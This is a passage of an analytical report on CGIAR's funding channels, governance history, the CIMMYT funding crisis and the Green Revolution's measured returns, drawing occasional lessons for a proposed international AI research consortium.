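The evaluators wanted the Bank to abandon matching and persuade donors to earmark less. In 2010 CGIAR tried a structural solution, a common Trust Fund with three "windows" that give donors different amounts of control. Donors can also bypass the fund by making bilateral grants to a centre. The amounts below come from the budget that CGIAR (2025) approved in December 2025.

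| Channel | What the donor chooses | Expected for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Window 1 | The amount only; CGIAR divides it among programmes | $104.1 million |
| Window 2 | A research programme | $92.5 million |
| Window 3 | A centre | About $485 million, including bilateral grants |
| Bilateral grant | A centre and usually a project | Counted with Window 3 |

Only Window 1 is fully pooled funding. Window 3 was probably a concession to donors, many of whom had worked with a particular centre for decades and would not give up choosing it. It at least brought some of their money into the common fund, but it also let governments take part in the reform without changing how they gave money.

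The figure of $485 million for Window 3 and bilateral money in 2026 is inferred from a charge on that money. CGIAR's central bodies charge 2 per cent and expected to collect $9.7 million that year.

If the $485 million figure is right, CGIAR's total funding for 2026 would be about $690 million, and the $104.1 million of Window 1 money, which is free of earmarks, would make up about 15 per cent of it. The share could be lower if the charge does not apply to some grants. The same Window 1 money is about 10 per cent of the $1 billion that the whole network had in 2024, though the two years are not really comparable because donors cut their support in between. Central bodies also take part of the Window 1 money, which left $84.5 million for the research programmes in the December budget.

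### The budget for 2026

CGIAR budgeted $221.1 million for its shared research programmes and central bodies in 2026. Its 2025 budget was $344 million, of which it expected to spend $264.4 million. The 2025 budget was cautious, since CGIAR would have had $442 million if every donor had paid in full. These figures exclude the centres' direct grants.

The revisions are so large because CGIAR has to plan its research before it has most of the money. Of the $201.7 million it expected in new Window 1 and 2 contributions for 2026, donors had paid or formally committed only about $84 million by November 2025. The other 58 per cent was pledged or merely hoped for, and CGIAR discounted it by 5 to 15 per cent depending on how risky it looked. A laboratory can rent fewer computers when a pledge fails, but it cannot easily dismiss a team of specialists and rehire them later in the year.

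The outlook then improved. In *2025–30 Science & Innovation Portfolio*, a paper for the June council meeting, Milach and Sundstrom (2026) put expected funding for the research programmes at $229.1 million as of mid-April. This was 29 per cent more than the $176.9 million in the December budget and slightly above the 2025 level of $219.6 million, but still well below the $289 million that CGIAR had expected at the start of 2025.

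Donors earmarked nearly nine-tenths of the extra money. Earmarked (Window 2) contributions to the programmes rose by $46.4 million, while unearmarked (Window 1) contributions rose by only $5.7 million. The programme for training and sharing skills received more than three times its planned budget, while the sustainable farming programme remained 26 per cent below its 2025 level.

CGIAR now uses Window 1 much as the World Bank once used its grant. When expected earmarked money for the gene banks fell from $6.5 million to $4.9 million, CGIAR made up the difference with unearmarked money, keeping their total at $26.5 million. But a programme that attracts unexpected earmarked money keeps its planned share of Window 1, so popular programmes can still end up with a larger share of total funding. With so little unearmarked money, CGIAR can protect a few essential services but cannot rebalance the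 whole portfolio.

### CIMMYT and the American cuts

The International Maize and Wheat Improvement Center, one of CGIAR's founding centres, was hit especially hard when the Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025. It lost about $80 million, roughly 40 per cent of its budget. The centre, known by its Spanish acronym CIMMYT, works outside Mexico City and keeps more than 150,000 types of wheat and maize.

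Accounts differ on how much of this was American money. Carlos Vazquez Ochoa, the agriculture minister at Mexico's embassy in Washington, attributes the whole $80 million to the United States in The Fence Post's *Mexican official pleads with US to fund Borlaug’s CIMMYT* and says 500 researchers were affected. CIMMYT's director, Bram Govaerts, put the American withdrawal at $60 million in Ted Alcorn's *For the World’s Food Supply, Federal Funding Cuts Have Long-Term Impacts* (Pulitzer Center, 2026). Alcorn's *America’s Retreat From Agricultural Science* (Pulitzer Center, 2026) describes other donors pulling back too, which may explain the difference.

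Vazquez Ochoa said that China was the only country interested in replacing the money, and that it wanted to "relocate" the centre closer to China. Alcorn reports that Chinese conditions could eventually limit access to CIMMYT's seed collection. These claims deserve some caution because they come mainly from Mexican and American sources rather than a published Chinese offer, and Mexico had an interest in alarming Washington. Govaerts confirmed only that Chinese scientists, businesses and officials were visiting more often.

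The alarm brought in American money, at least for a while. In November 2025 the US State Department warned Congress about Chinese access to valuable data and promised CIMMYT $32 million from a fund for countering Chinese influence. Francisco Bencosme, a former USAID official, pointed out that this was a one-off payment from a fund with a different purpose. In February 2026 CIMMYT welcomed an American award of $40 million for breeding, seed conservation and disease surveillance (CIMMYT 2026). It is unclear whether this included the $32 million. In Mexico News Daily's *US invests $40 million in Mexican agricultural research center*, the American ambassador justified the award on grounds of national security, supply chains and American leadership in agricultural science.

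Rivalry between two powers can bring in money quickly, though on terms that suit the rivals. An AI consortium would be more exposed to such terms than a wheat centre, because the rivals would be more tempted to control its computers, staff and unpublished models. A donor that provides 40 per cent of the budget can do great harm by leaving, and whoever replaces it can ask for a great deal in return.

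Companies that depend on public research don't necessarily fill such gaps either. Bayer, the world's largest seed and farm-chemical supplier, spends nearly $2.5 billion a year on its own agricultural research, mostly on products it can sell. One of its executives told Alcorn that everybody, Bayer included, relied on CIMMYT to catch new crop diseases early. This is the free-riding that public goods theory predicts. Governments can also cut such research without immediate consequences. The economist Philip Pardey expects today's cuts to affect farm productivity in the 2030s and 2040s.

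Like CIMMYT, Alliance Bioversity International - CIAT, which includes the original Colombian centre, is in difficulty. Its *Finances* reports that it took in $177 million in 2025 but carried out $188 million of work, and had reserves for about 86 days. *Agrifood science in transition* (2025) records that total foreign aid had already fallen by 7.1 per cent between 2023 and 2024, before the dismantling of USAID.

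### Asking donors to earmark less

In June 2026, two organisations that support agricultural research, one Australian and one American, called on donors to give at least 75 per cent of their regular CGIAR contributions as general support. Their reasons, given in the Crawford Fund's *Driving Strategic Investments in International Agricultural Research* (2026), are mostly practical. Scientists with flexible funding spend less time writing proposals and reports, can keep a team together to work on a long-term problem, and can respond when a new pest appears. The Fund estimates that donors now give only about a third of their CGIAR funding to the network as a whole or to its established programmes.

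The case for flexible money is good, but the World Bank's evaluators made a similar appeal in 2003 without success. A minister who pays for drought-resistant maize in Kenya can show voters a result more easily than one who pays for a share of everything CGIAR did that year. Events in the spring of 2026 also suggest that donors will give extra money when they can choose its use, and some of it might never have come otherwise.

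The Crawford Fund calls CGIAR's central structures expensive, complicated and resistant to setting priorities, which gives donors another reason to hesitate. A donor who agrees is unlikely to want to give those structures three-quarters of its contribution. The proposal sensibly addresses this by counting unrestricted gifts to a single centre towards the 75 per cent. That would give scientists at popular centres more freedom, but it would not help a centre that no donor had chosen.

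CGIAR's remedy is to make pooled giving more attractive. *Working Group on Incentives for Portfolio Funding (W1/2)* (Mendes, 2025) sets out a plan to give a council seat to every donor whose contributions pass a threshold, with contributions still weighted in favour of pooled money. New donors could qualify by pledging for at least three years. Governments would get a seat they want in exchange for giving up control over details. The plan would also tie influence more closely to wealth, which would be awkward for an AI consortium that claimed to act for all countries.

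### Multi-year pledges and endowments

Longer pledges would help with planning even if the money remained earmarked. CGIAR's *Chair's Summary, SC23* (2025) records both a multi-year pledge and a single-year one. At the council meeting of 10–11 December 2025, Norway committed 264 million kroner, or roughly $26 million, for 2026 to 2028. Switzerland committed $15.5 million for 2025, with three weeks of the year left. Even three years is short for a breeder who needs ten to produce a new wheat variety, and a government could still break a longer pledge, just as it can close its whole aid agency.

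An endowment offers better protection because the donor has already paid. The Crop Trust, a separate organisation that helps to maintain the world's gene banks, invests its endowment and spends part of the returns each year. The fund stood at $398 million at the end of 2025, after returns of 7.3 per cent in 2024 and 14.3 per cent in 2025 (Crop Trust, *Finance and Investment*). In June, the Crop Trust (2026) listed $81.5 million from the United States, second only to Germany. That money stayed invested when USAID's annual grants stopped. Seed companies and their associations, which use the same crop diversity, have contributed only about 1 per cent of the $302 million received.

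The drawback of an endowment is the capital it requires. CGIAR's *Working Group on Innovative Finance Modalities* (2025) projects a return of 2 to 4 per cent a year. At 3 per cent, an endowment would need about $880 million to cover the gene banks' $26.5 million for 2026, and $3.5 billion to replace that year's Window 1 money. Governments that are cutting aid are unlikely to pay decades of support in advance, and a bad year on the stock market could reduce the endowment's income just when donors were also short of money.

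An endowment could not realistically fund a frontier AI laboratory. The European laboratory that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would initially cost 10 to 12 billion euros a year, which would require an endowment of well over 300 billion euros yielding 3 per cent a year. Shared safety resources are much cheaper to maintain. A fund the size of the Crop Trust's would yield about $12 million a year, which could pay a small permanent staff to write new tests and run a public database of accidents.

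## How CGIAR is governed and why it keeps reorganising

CGIAR has reorganised its central bodies about every five years since 2001. Most of these reforms were meant to solve the same problem. By the founders' design, nobody has the authority to decide how a dozen or more independent centres should spend money from dozens of independent donors.

### Six founding principles

In his 1969 letter proposing the scheme, Robert McNamara used the word "consortium". The founders chose "consultative group" instead because it seemed to commit donors to less. The group had no legal existence and never devised a way of voting. Selçuk Özgediz, who worked for CGIAR for 27 years and wrote its official history, identifies four principles behind this design. The World Bank's 2003 evaluation adds informal status and political neutrality.

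| Principle | How it helped at first | What went wrong later |
|---|---|---|
| Donor sovereignty | Governments could join without giving up control of their aid money | Donors tied money to favourite regions and projects, and even to their own nationals |
| Centre autonomy | Scientists could run their research without waiting for a distant headquarters | Centres competed for the same donors and resisted mergers |
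| Consensus | A small group stayed united because it never outvoted anyone | Any member could block a reform |
| Independent technical advice | Donors, few of whom were scientists, had a common plan to follow | Donors with their own priorities stopped following it |
| Informal status | The group could start quickly and add centres as it went | It could not sign contracts or enforce its decisions |
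| Political neutrality | Governments that disagreed about much else could fund the same research | Members brought diplomatic and ideological disputes into the group |

The principles suited a small group of donors who wanted roughly the same thing. By 2002 the group had grown from 18 members to 62, including 24 developing and transition economies. This gave a seat to more of the countries that used the research, usually for the minimum contribution of $500,000 a year, but it made agreement harder. Ismail Serageldin, who chaired the group from 1994 to 2000, defined consensus as "a decision everyone can live with". To reach consensus, the chair canvassed members beforehand and called a break if somebody still objected.

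CGIAR found it difficult to stay neutral as its membership grew. In 1990 its scientific advisers recommended admitting a vegetable research centre based in Taiwan. China had joined in 1984, so the donors put off the decision, and the centre was never admitted. In 2002 the committee representing non-governmental organisations suspended relations with CGIAR, accusing it of following a corporate agenda.

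### How scientists guided the early decisions

The founding of ICRISAT, the crop research institute for the semi-arid tropics, shows how independent advice was meant to work. In December 1970 the prospective donors considered studies for five new centres and found only ICRISAT ready to go ahead. The Technical Advisory Committee, with twelve members from rich and developing countries, was formed the following May. At its first meeting it compared existing research with what developing countries needed, and found too little research on rain-fed crops such as sorghum and millet. It endorsed the institute, and the donors asked the Ford Foundation to set it up. India agreed to host it, and it opened in 1972.

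The committee then reviewed the institute's budget each year, as it did for every centre. Centres had good reason to listen as long as the World Bank filled the gaps in the budgets the committee recommended. From the mid-1970s, outside experts also reviewed each centre every five years.

The committee was slow to add subjects. Between 1971 and 1976 it considered fish farming eleven times, vegetables nine times and the water buffalo seven times, without CGIAR founding a centre for any of them. Donors rarely overruled the committee on scientific matters in those years. Total funding grew to $141 million by 1980, so donors could afford most of what the committee recommended.

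### How the committee lost its influence

In 1988 the donors asked the committee whether CGIAR should take in ten more organisations, which worked on subjects such as soils, fish and forests. The donors added forestry to the mission in 1989, before the committee had finished its study. A year later the committee recommended a single programme for forestry and agroforestry (growing trees alongside crops). Germany and others wanted a separate forestry centre, while Canada led those who wanted to keep an existing agroforestry centre unchanged. The donors settled the dispute by funding both centres.

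The expansion brought in far less new money than expected. The programmes approved for 1992 cost $332 million, but the donors pledged only $251 million. They asked the committee for ways to restructure the network. Serageldin, who had just become chair, asked it to withhold its proposals, and CGIAR never published them. Instead, the World Bank offered an extra $20 million, one dollar for every two that other donors added. CGIAR qualified for the full amount partly because its widened research agenda let it count more of what donors already gave. The World Bank's offer helped avoid a crisis, but it also spared the donors from deciding which centres they could no longer afford.

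The World Bank's evaluators blame the committee's decline mainly on earmarking and on the Bank's switch to matching other donors' contributions. These probably explain why the committee never recovered, but they cannot explain how the decline began, because the forestry decision came about five years before matching. CGIAR's history gives a more political reason. Officials had to persuade their own governments to keep paying, and showing that CGIAR was responding to current issues helped them do so.

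The committee may also have lost some influence because its scientific quality declined. In a survey for the evaluation, 51 per cent of respondents thought it had declined over the previous decade, and 23 per cent disagreed. Only a third of the 235 people approached replied, most of them insiders, so this is weak evidence. Özgediz suggests another possibility, that experienced centres needed less guidance than new ones.

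The mission spread partly because donors ignored their scientists, but the scientists also widened it themselves. Their committee led a review in 1985 that extended CGIAR's aim from growing more food to doing so sustainably and for the benefit of poor people. Later additions included climate change and the nutritional quality of crops. There was a reasonable case for each, but deciding by consensus made it much easier to add a subject than to drop one.

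### Two failed attempts at a central authority

By the late 1990s, companies were doing most of the world's crop biotechnology research, and CGIAR had no legal body that could negotiate with them on behalf of all the centres. A review panel led by Maurice Strong, one of CGIAR's founders, recommended turning it into a non-profit corporation with a central board and a full-time chief executive. The members rejected this in 1999 as too "top-down". They also complained that the review had cost too much and had not involved them enough, although the panel had consulted widely. Donors had already turned down milder proposals for a small executive or budget committee in 1976 and 1981.

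The centres then proposed a federation with legal status and a central board. This time some donors objected that the plan was "bottom-up" and would weaken their control over strategy and accountability. Both proposals would have given CGIAR a central legal body, but each would have moved power to people the other side did not trust. The World Bank's evaluators thought the federation's failure had delayed the reform process by two years.

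### The changes of 2001

The next chair, Ian Johnson, wanted quicker decisions and research programmes big enough to attract new money. A reform team spent four months on a plan that avoided merging centres. CGIAR adopted the team's four main proposals in 2001: an Executive Council to act between annual meetings, a Science Council to replace the Technical Advisory Committee, a joint office for administrative services, and large "Challenge Programs" that several centres and outside partners would run together.

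The Executive Council was supposed to consist mainly of donors. Centres and outside groups objected, so CGIAR gave it 21 members from all the groups involved. The council sped up business, but developing countries were less organised than the rich donors and could sit on it only if they had paid their dues in full. The World Bank's evaluators welcomed the council but wanted its members to answer to the groups they represented.

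They were more doubtful about the Science Council, which would concentrate on the quality of research and have little say in dividing up money. For its first big task, the council drew up 20 priorities covering more than 100 activities. CGIAR approved the priorities but did not rank them. The centres had little reason to change their plans, because the council had no money to offer them and donors kept following their own priorities.

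The Challenge Programs were supposed to cover half of all research within five years. Centres feared losing money to them, and CGIAR started only four in that time. Some people told the evaluators that the programs were also a way to let weak centres "die on the vine", which would avoid an argument over closures. But donors could still fund a favourite centre directly, so competition for the new programs was unlikely to force it to close.

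In 2003 CGIAR closed a centre, a service in The Hague that advised national research systems. An outside panel had found that it achieved only modest results in 20 years. The donors had no legal power to shut it, so they formally asked its board to dissolve it. The board depended on their money and complied.

They had no such success with ICRISAT. A review panel recommended moving its headquarters and most of its programmes from India to Africa. India's delegate objected strongly, and CGIAR set up two task forces to study all its operations in Africa. The task forces proposed grouping the centres based in Africa into two organisations, one for western and central Africa and one for eastern and southern Africa. By the end of 2006 the centres had made almost no progress towards joint governance, and ICRISAT's headquarters stayed in India.

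### Separating the funders from the researchers

Kathy Sierra, a World Bank vice-president who became chair in 2006, wondered whether an informal group of donors should be managing research centres. CGIAR's chairs had warned the board of the founding centre in Colombia about its finances year after year, but the centre still ran into financial difficulty, and Sierra had to persuade it to reconstitute its board. Donors also complained that the centres' work did not match the agreed priorities, though this was partly because the donors earmarked their funding.

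In 2008, CGIAR approved a reform that separated the "funders" from the "doers". The donors would pay into a common fund, run by a Fund Council. The centres would form a legal body, the Consortium, to draw up a strategy and manage research programmes involving several centres. Contracts between the two sides would specify what the donors were paying for.

The main dispute was over who should appoint the Consortium's board. One working group wanted the donors to do it, while the centres and an independent review panel wanted the centres to. The centres won, which left the Consortium in the awkward position of answering to the centres while controlling the flow of pooled money to them.

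The joint strategy received final approval in July 2011, a year late, and the Consortium's first chief executive resigned the same year. Administrative costs ranged from 5 to 20 per cent of a programme's budget. Özgediz calls Sierra's handling of the reform "almost textbook perfect" because it involved everyone concerned from the start, but warns that it was too early to judge the results. The new structure lasted about six years, until CGIAR replaced it in 2016 with a System Council for the donors and a new central organisation with its own board.

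### One CGIAR and the Integrated Partnership

In November 2019 the System Council endorsed a more ambitious plan, One CGIAR. The centres still had overlapping programmes and dealt separately with the same governments and donors. The plan was to give them a common board, a single executive team and shared services, and to persuade donors to pool more of their money.

Critics saw this as a takeover by the centre and its main donors. In an open letter in July 2020, the International Panel of Experts on Sustainable Food Systems argued that a small circle was pushing the reform through without enough support from the countries it was supposed to help. The objection was fair, because CGIAR describes its work as a global public good. On paper, developing countries had done better under the previous structure. In 2011 the Fund Council had eight seats for rich donors and eight for developing countries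 and one of their regional associations. But these seats gave developing countries a say only over the common fund, and donors could send their money elsewhere.

Some centres stayed out of One CGIAR's full integration. Under the present arrangement, called the Integrated Partnership, the centres remain separate legal bodies with their own boards but work within a common strategy and set of programmes under a shared board. This is closer to the federation the centres proposed in 2000 than to the corporation Strong's panel wanted.

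### The critique of June 2026

The June 2026 appeal for less earmarking also criticised how CGIAR is run. It was signed by Cary Fowler, president of the Food Security Leadership Council in the United States, and Shaun Coffey, chief executive of Australia's Crawford Fund. Their first objection is that CGIAR has too many goals. Its current strategy has eight science programmes, another for spreading results, three "accelerators" and five "impact areas" that cover 13 concepts, from biodiversity to jobs. Fowler and Coffey would make sustainable growth in farm productivity the main objective and treat benefits such as better nutrition as results of that growth. A single main objective would make it easier to choose between projects, but a donor who cares mainly about forests or women's incomes might then give less.

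Fowler and Coffey also want to replace the headquarters in southern France with a small team spread across the centres. The team would divide the pooled funds, deal with new donors and coordinate data, seed collections and a few shared research priorities. On other subjects, the centre with the most expertise would lead. Fowler and Coffey would consider merging centres that spend less than $50 million a year or do closely related work.

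They argue that reorganisation cannot produce cooperation while centres gain more by competing. They propose basing scientists' promotions partly on reviews by colleagues at other centres, lending staff between centres and funding joint projects. Their argument fits the record well, since the centres kept competing under several different structures, and it weakens the case for another reorganisation. CGIAR had a small central staff and independent centres in its first decades, and that arrangement worked best when money was growing and the scientists' advice influenced where it went. A smaller headquarters would save money but do little to reduce rivalry unless donors also earmarked less of their funding.

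The best argument for integration is that independent centres have failed at some tasks that required cooperation. In the late 1990s they formed a group to write a joint strategy on climate change. According to CGIAR's history, competition between the centres got in the way, and they produced little more than a list of what each was already doing. African research organisations complained for years that they could not deal separately with 15 or 16 centres. In 2008 Sierra argued for integration, citing duplicated work and the lack of a common strategy. A small coordinating team might have handled the African complaint, but a climate strategy would have required somebody with enough authority to tell a centre to change its plans.

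### Problems of many donors and problems of farming

Any consortium with many voluntary donors would face some of these difficulties. Its institutes would compete for the same money, and its mission would tend to grow because each new goal could bring in a supporter. Its paperwork would grow too. CGIAR introduced central reviews partly to replace those of individual donors, but donors who funded particular projects usually wanted separate evaluations anyway.

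Other difficulties come from farming. CGIAR organised some centres by crop and others by region, then added centres for services, policy and natural resources. Research on maize in Africa could therefore belong to the maize centre in Mexico or the tropical farming centre in Nigeria, and the Technical Advisory Committee had to help divide the work. Crops also grow differently in different soils and climates, so the research has to take place in many countries.

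An AI laboratory could avoid much of this by putting most of its researchers on one site. Governments would still compete to host it, and India's defence of ICRISAT suggests that the laboratory would be hard to move later. The dispute over Taiwan could recur and be more serious, because an AI consortium would need Taiwan's chips and China is a leading developer of AI.

The founders of an AI consortium could protect scientific advice by reserving part of every contribution for the projects that independent scientists rank highest. They could also let a majority of members close a programme or admit a new member. Such rules would be easiest to agree on at the beginning, because under consensus every member would later have to consent to losing its veto. But CGIAR attracted its first donors partly by asking them to give up little control, and stricter rules might keep some governments from joining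 an AI consortium.

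## How CGIAR's varieties reached farmers and what they were worth

CGIAR's centres breed new varieties but depend on others to get them to farmers. A centre makes the crosses and sends promising lines abroad for trials. A national research system tests them and often crosses them with local plants. The government then approves a variety for release, seed growers multiply it, and farmers decide whether to sow it. The centre controls the breeding and shares control of the trials, but it has little say in the later steps.

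### From Mexico to India

Short-stalked wheat passed through all these stages unusually fast in South Asia. It came from a breeding programme that the Rockefeller Foundation and the Mexican government started in 1943 and that later became part of CIMMYT. The breeders first worked on leaf rust, a disease that cuts yields, and released a resistant variety in 1948. In the mid-1950s they began working on the plant's height. Traditional wheat tends to topple over when farmers fertilise it heavily (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021, *Two Blades of Grass*). Semi-dwarf wheat has shorter, stiffer stalks that can hold up a heavy head of grain, and puts more of its energy into that grain.

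From 1960 the programme also ran trials abroad. It shipped identical sets of experimental lines to partners in other countries, who planted them under set instructions and compared them with local varieties. The partners sent their results back to Mexico, where scientists analysed and published them for everyone. According to *CIMMYT’s Early Years* (2024), a chapter in a history of CGIAR, the trials also trained the partners' staff and gave the breeders material for new crosses. A country could release a line as it was or breed from it. (Centres now send seed under material transfer agreements, contracts that set conditions on its use.)

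Norman Borlaug, who led the wheat work, took semi-dwarf seed to India in 1963. India released two of the Mexican varieties in 1965, and Pakistan released semi-dwarfs at about the same time. Farmers could save and share the seed, so the wheat could spread without a seed company. It spread across South Asia in less time than it had taken to breed. By 1970 farmers in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nepal had planted nearly 10 million hectares of it. By 1977–78 the area had doubled, to about two-thirds of those countries' wheat land.

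New rice varieties spread in a similar way from IRRI, the rice institute in the Philippines. In the early years, IRRI's breeders made more than 2,500 crosses a year on average, whereas India's national rice programme was making a few dozen at most around 1960. One of IRRI's first crosses produced IR8, the first of the new rice varieties to spread on a huge scale. The new varieties of both crops spread fastest where farmers had irrigation. Irrigated fields are fairly alike across countries, so a variety that does well in one country will often do well in another.

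### What national research systems contributed

The first varieties did not suit most farmers, even in India. *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century* (Evenson and Gollin, 2001) reports that farmers would have planted the first semi-dwarf rices on only about 35 per cent of the country's irrigated and rainfed rice land. Breeders then added resistance to pests, diseases and other local stresses, and the share rose above 80 per cent.

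A study commissioned by CGIAR covered 11 food crops in developing countries between 1965 and 1998. It counted more than 8,000 releases of modern varieties but only about 6,000 distinct varieties, because several countries often released the same one. Crosses made at the international centres produced 36 per cent of the releases. National programmes bred another 22 per cent from crosses with at least one ancestor from a centre. They also bred most of the rest, without the centres' crosses, and private firms supplied less than 5 per cent. If each variety is counted only once, the centres' share of the crosses falls to 20 to 25 per cent.

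The centres did this with only about 3 per cent of the developing world's maize researchers and 4 per cent of its wheat researchers. The strong national programmes in the United States, Japan and Europe bred hardly any of the varieties. This is good evidence for an international consortium, because it suggests that the research that rich countries did for their own farmers would not have produced the Green Revolution.

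The centres also made national research more productive. National breeding programmes doubled their resources between 1975 and 1995. Evenson and Gollin estimate that this alone would have produced 70 per cent more varieties, but with the centres' germplasm to breed from, output more than doubled. The germplasm also seems to have led governments to spend about 15 per cent more on breeding. This is the opposite of what Blomquist and colleagues fear might happen with free AI safety research, though CGIAR's partners were governments with farmers to serve, not competing firms.

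### Why Africa waited

In the 1960s and 1970s, national and international programmes tried to save time in sub-Saharan Africa by introducing improved varieties from Asia and Latin America instead of breeding from plants that already suited African conditions. Governments released a fair number of these varieties, but farmers adopted few of them apart from wheat. More suitable varieties arrived only in the 1980s, after breeders had worked with locally adapted plants. In the 1970s and 1980s, new varieties added roughly 1 per cent a year to Asian farm productivity and about a quarter as much in sub-Saharan Africa.

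African farmers also relied more on crops that scientists had neglected. Breeders of cassava, millet and sorghum had much less earlier research to build on than wheat and rice breeders, who could start from decades of work in North America, Europe and Japan. The first successful varieties of most root crops came later than those of any cereal.

Something similar had happened with hybrid maize in the United States. Farmers in Iowa first adopted it about 20 years after scientists developed the method, and farmers in Alabama had to wait another 20 years. The economist Zvi Griliches traced the delay in Alabama to a lack of suitable seed rather than to the farmers. Hybrids bred for Iowa were of no use in Alabama, and nobody had yet bred any for Alabama.

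Researchers disagree about how much government capacity mattered. Gollin and colleagues argue that a lack of it did little to limit the spread of the new varieties, because the seed was free and farmers passed it on. Their statistical method depends on this assumption, since otherwise well-run countries might have both adopted more varieties and grown faster for other reasons. The argument works for Mexican wheat in the Punjab, where the imported variety already suited the land. Where imported varieties did not suit the land, somebody had to run local trials and breed better ones, and Gollin and colleagues acknowledge that national programmes did part of this work.

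Money alone did not provide that capacity. Relative to farm output, African governments spent at least as much on farm research as Asian governments. Evenson and Gollin therefore attribute Africa's delay mainly to a late start on the right crops, though they accept that institutions sometimes failed too. CGIAR could train a country's breeders, but it could not guarantee their salaries or run their experimental stations for decades. Alston, Pardey and Rao (2020), in *The Payoff to Investing in CGIAR Research*, found that a third of Africa's national systems spent less in 2015 than in 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

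### Why maize was harder than wheat and rice

Maize had the same problems, but worse. Byerlee and Edmeades (2024), in *Fifty Years of Change in Maize Research at CIMMYT*, point out that nearly all tropical maize depends on rain. It grows at different altitudes and on different soils, and it is sensitive to day length. People also want different grain for tortillas, porridge and animal feed. In 1967 CIMMYT and a Mexican college began a project to raise yields among small farmers in the highland Puebla valley. Despite more than two decades of earlier maize research in Mexico, the scientists could not find an improved variety that beat the ones local farmers had developed.

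International trials worked less well for maize too. CIMMYT created 28 breeding populations and tested them at dozens of sites. Collecting results from both hemispheres took two years, and many national programmes could not run precise field trials. The network gave breeders in many countries access to new material, but it was an inefficient way to improve the crop.

Seed supply was another difficulty. Hybrid maize yields more, but a country needs an industry to supply new seed every year. Ernest Sprague, who ran CIMMYT's maize programme from 1970, had seen India produce hybrid seed slowly and unevenly. He insisted on open-pollinated varieties, whose seed farmers can save, even if they yielded somewhat less. George Sprague, an American maize geneticist and no relation, disagreed and pointed to Kenya, where small farmers were buying hybrids. Most countries without a strong hybrid programme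 followed CIMMYT. By the 1980s, about two-thirds of the varieties that public programmes released in the tropics and subtropics were open-pollinated.

CIMMYT's most expensive disappointment was a maize with better protein. In 1963 scientists at Purdue University discovered a gene that raised the grain's content of lysine, an essential nutrient, by 69 per cent. The United Nations Development Programme gave CIMMYT the equivalent of $64 million in 2020 dollars between 1971 and 1984 to make use of it. By 1975 most nutritionists had decided that hungry people mainly lacked calories rather than protein. The early varieties also yielded less and suffered more from pests. CIMMYT eventually bred a version that looked like ordinary maize, but buyers could not recognise it and would not pay more for it, so farmers had no reason to grow it. AI developers might be just as slow to adopt a safety method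 whose benefits their customers could not see.

### What the Green Revolution was worth

Evenson and Gollin estimated the benefits of the new varieties using an economic model of 18 farm commodities in 37 countries and groups of countries. They simulated what would have happened without the gains from plant breeding in developing countries since 1965. In this simulation, food crop prices in 1999 were 35 to 66 per cent higher than they really were. The share of young children who were malnourished was 6 to 8 percentage points higher, or 32 to 42 million more malnourished children.

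A second simulation removed only the international centres, on the assumption that national programmes would have made up part of the loss by producing 25 to 50 per cent more varieties than they actually did. In that scenario, about 50 to 60 per cent of the Green Revolution would still have happened.

Gollin and colleagues statistically analyzed data from 90 developing countries. For each crop, they identified the year the first high-yielding variety became available internationally, then checked whether yields rose after that year relative to crops that had no such variety yet. The timing depended on international breeders and not on how well any one country was doing, so a rise was probably due to the varieties. They then used what each country had grown before the Green Revolution to estimate how much it stood to gain. A country that grew mainly rice would benefit earlier than one that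 grew mainly cassava.

"Two Blades of Grass: The Impact of the Green Revolution" estimates that the new varieties raised food-crop yields by 44 per cent between 1965 and 2010. It also estimates that if the Green Revolution had come ten years later, income per person in the developing countries studied would have been 17 per cent lower in 2010.

Alston and colleagues thought that a 2019 version of this research greatly exaggerated the effect on income. They suspected that some of the gains attributed to the new varieties came from fertiliser, water and machinery. Gollin and colleagues revised the paper substantially before publishing it. They suggest the effect could be large because when farming needs fewer workers, people can move to manufacturing, where they usually produce more. Even if the 17 per cent estimate is right, it covers the whole Green Revolution, including the work of national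 programmes.

CGIAR's supporters now often quote a 2024 study by Keith Fuglie and Ruben Echeverria in the journal *World Development*. The Crawford Fund cites its figures that crop technologies developed with the centres cover 221 million hectares and raise economic welfare by $47 billion a year, or a little over $200 per hectare. Seed World's *CGIAR Delivers $47B per Year Benefit* (2024) puts the total for 1961–2020 at $1,334 billion. ISAAA (2024), a group that promotes crop biotechnology, lists India, China and Nigeria as the main beneficiaries among 92 countries. Today's benefits come from decades of past spending, much of it by national partners, so dividing $47 billion by CGIAR's budget of about $1 billion does not show a return of 47 to 1.

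### The return of ten to one

Research costs money now and pays off much later, so economists convert costs and benefits to their value at a single date before comparing them. If B is the benefit and C the cost in each year, and r is the yearly discount rate, then:

Benefit–cost ratio = (B<sub>0</sub> + B<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) + B<sub>2</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>2</sup> + …) ÷ (C<sub>0</sub> + C<sub>1</sub>/(1 + r) + C<sub>2</sub>/(1 + r)<sup>2</sup> + …)

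Suppose a new variety costs $10 million to breed today and brings farmers and consumers $5 million a year from year 11 to year 30. The benefits add up to $100 million, ten times the cost. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, those benefits are worth $38 million today, so the ratio of benefits to cost is 3.8. At 3 per cent the ratio would be 5.5, and at 10 per cent it would be 1.6. A ratio above 1 means the research was worth its cost at the chosen rate.

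Alston and colleagues found 115 studies of the returns to CGIAR research. They converted the results to a common discount rate of 5 per cent where they could and dropped some that did not fit, which left 203 ratios of benefits to costs from 78 studies. These ranged from 0.6 to 230, with a median of 9.5. A few very large values raised the mean to 26.3. They settled on a return of about 10 to 1 and thought the true figure generally lay between 5 and 15.

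The median for developing countries' own public research was 8.3. Alston and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between CGIAR and national research, so their results do not prove that an international consortium is better. They also warn against concluding that governments could simply move CGIAR's money to national programmes, because the centres and the national programmes produced many of these gains together.

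### How much of the credit belongs to CGIAR

To check the result, Alston and colleagues added up the benefits from nine studies of very successful projects, most of them on new varieties of crops such as rice, wheat and potatoes. They converted all amounts to 2016 values at 5 per cent a year, so a dollar from 1966 counts as about $11.50. The benefits came to $1,783 billion, compared with CGIAR spending of $59.7 billion from 1960 to 2010. The ratio of benefits to spending depends heavily on how much of the benefit is credited to CGIAR. The first three rows below are their results, and the last two apply smaller shares to the same totals.

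| Share of benefits credited to CGIAR | Benefits, in billions | Benefit–cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1,783 | 29.9 |
| 50% | $891 | 14.9 |
| 25% | $446 | 7.5 |
| 10% | $178 | 3.0 |
| 3.3% | $60 | 1.0 |

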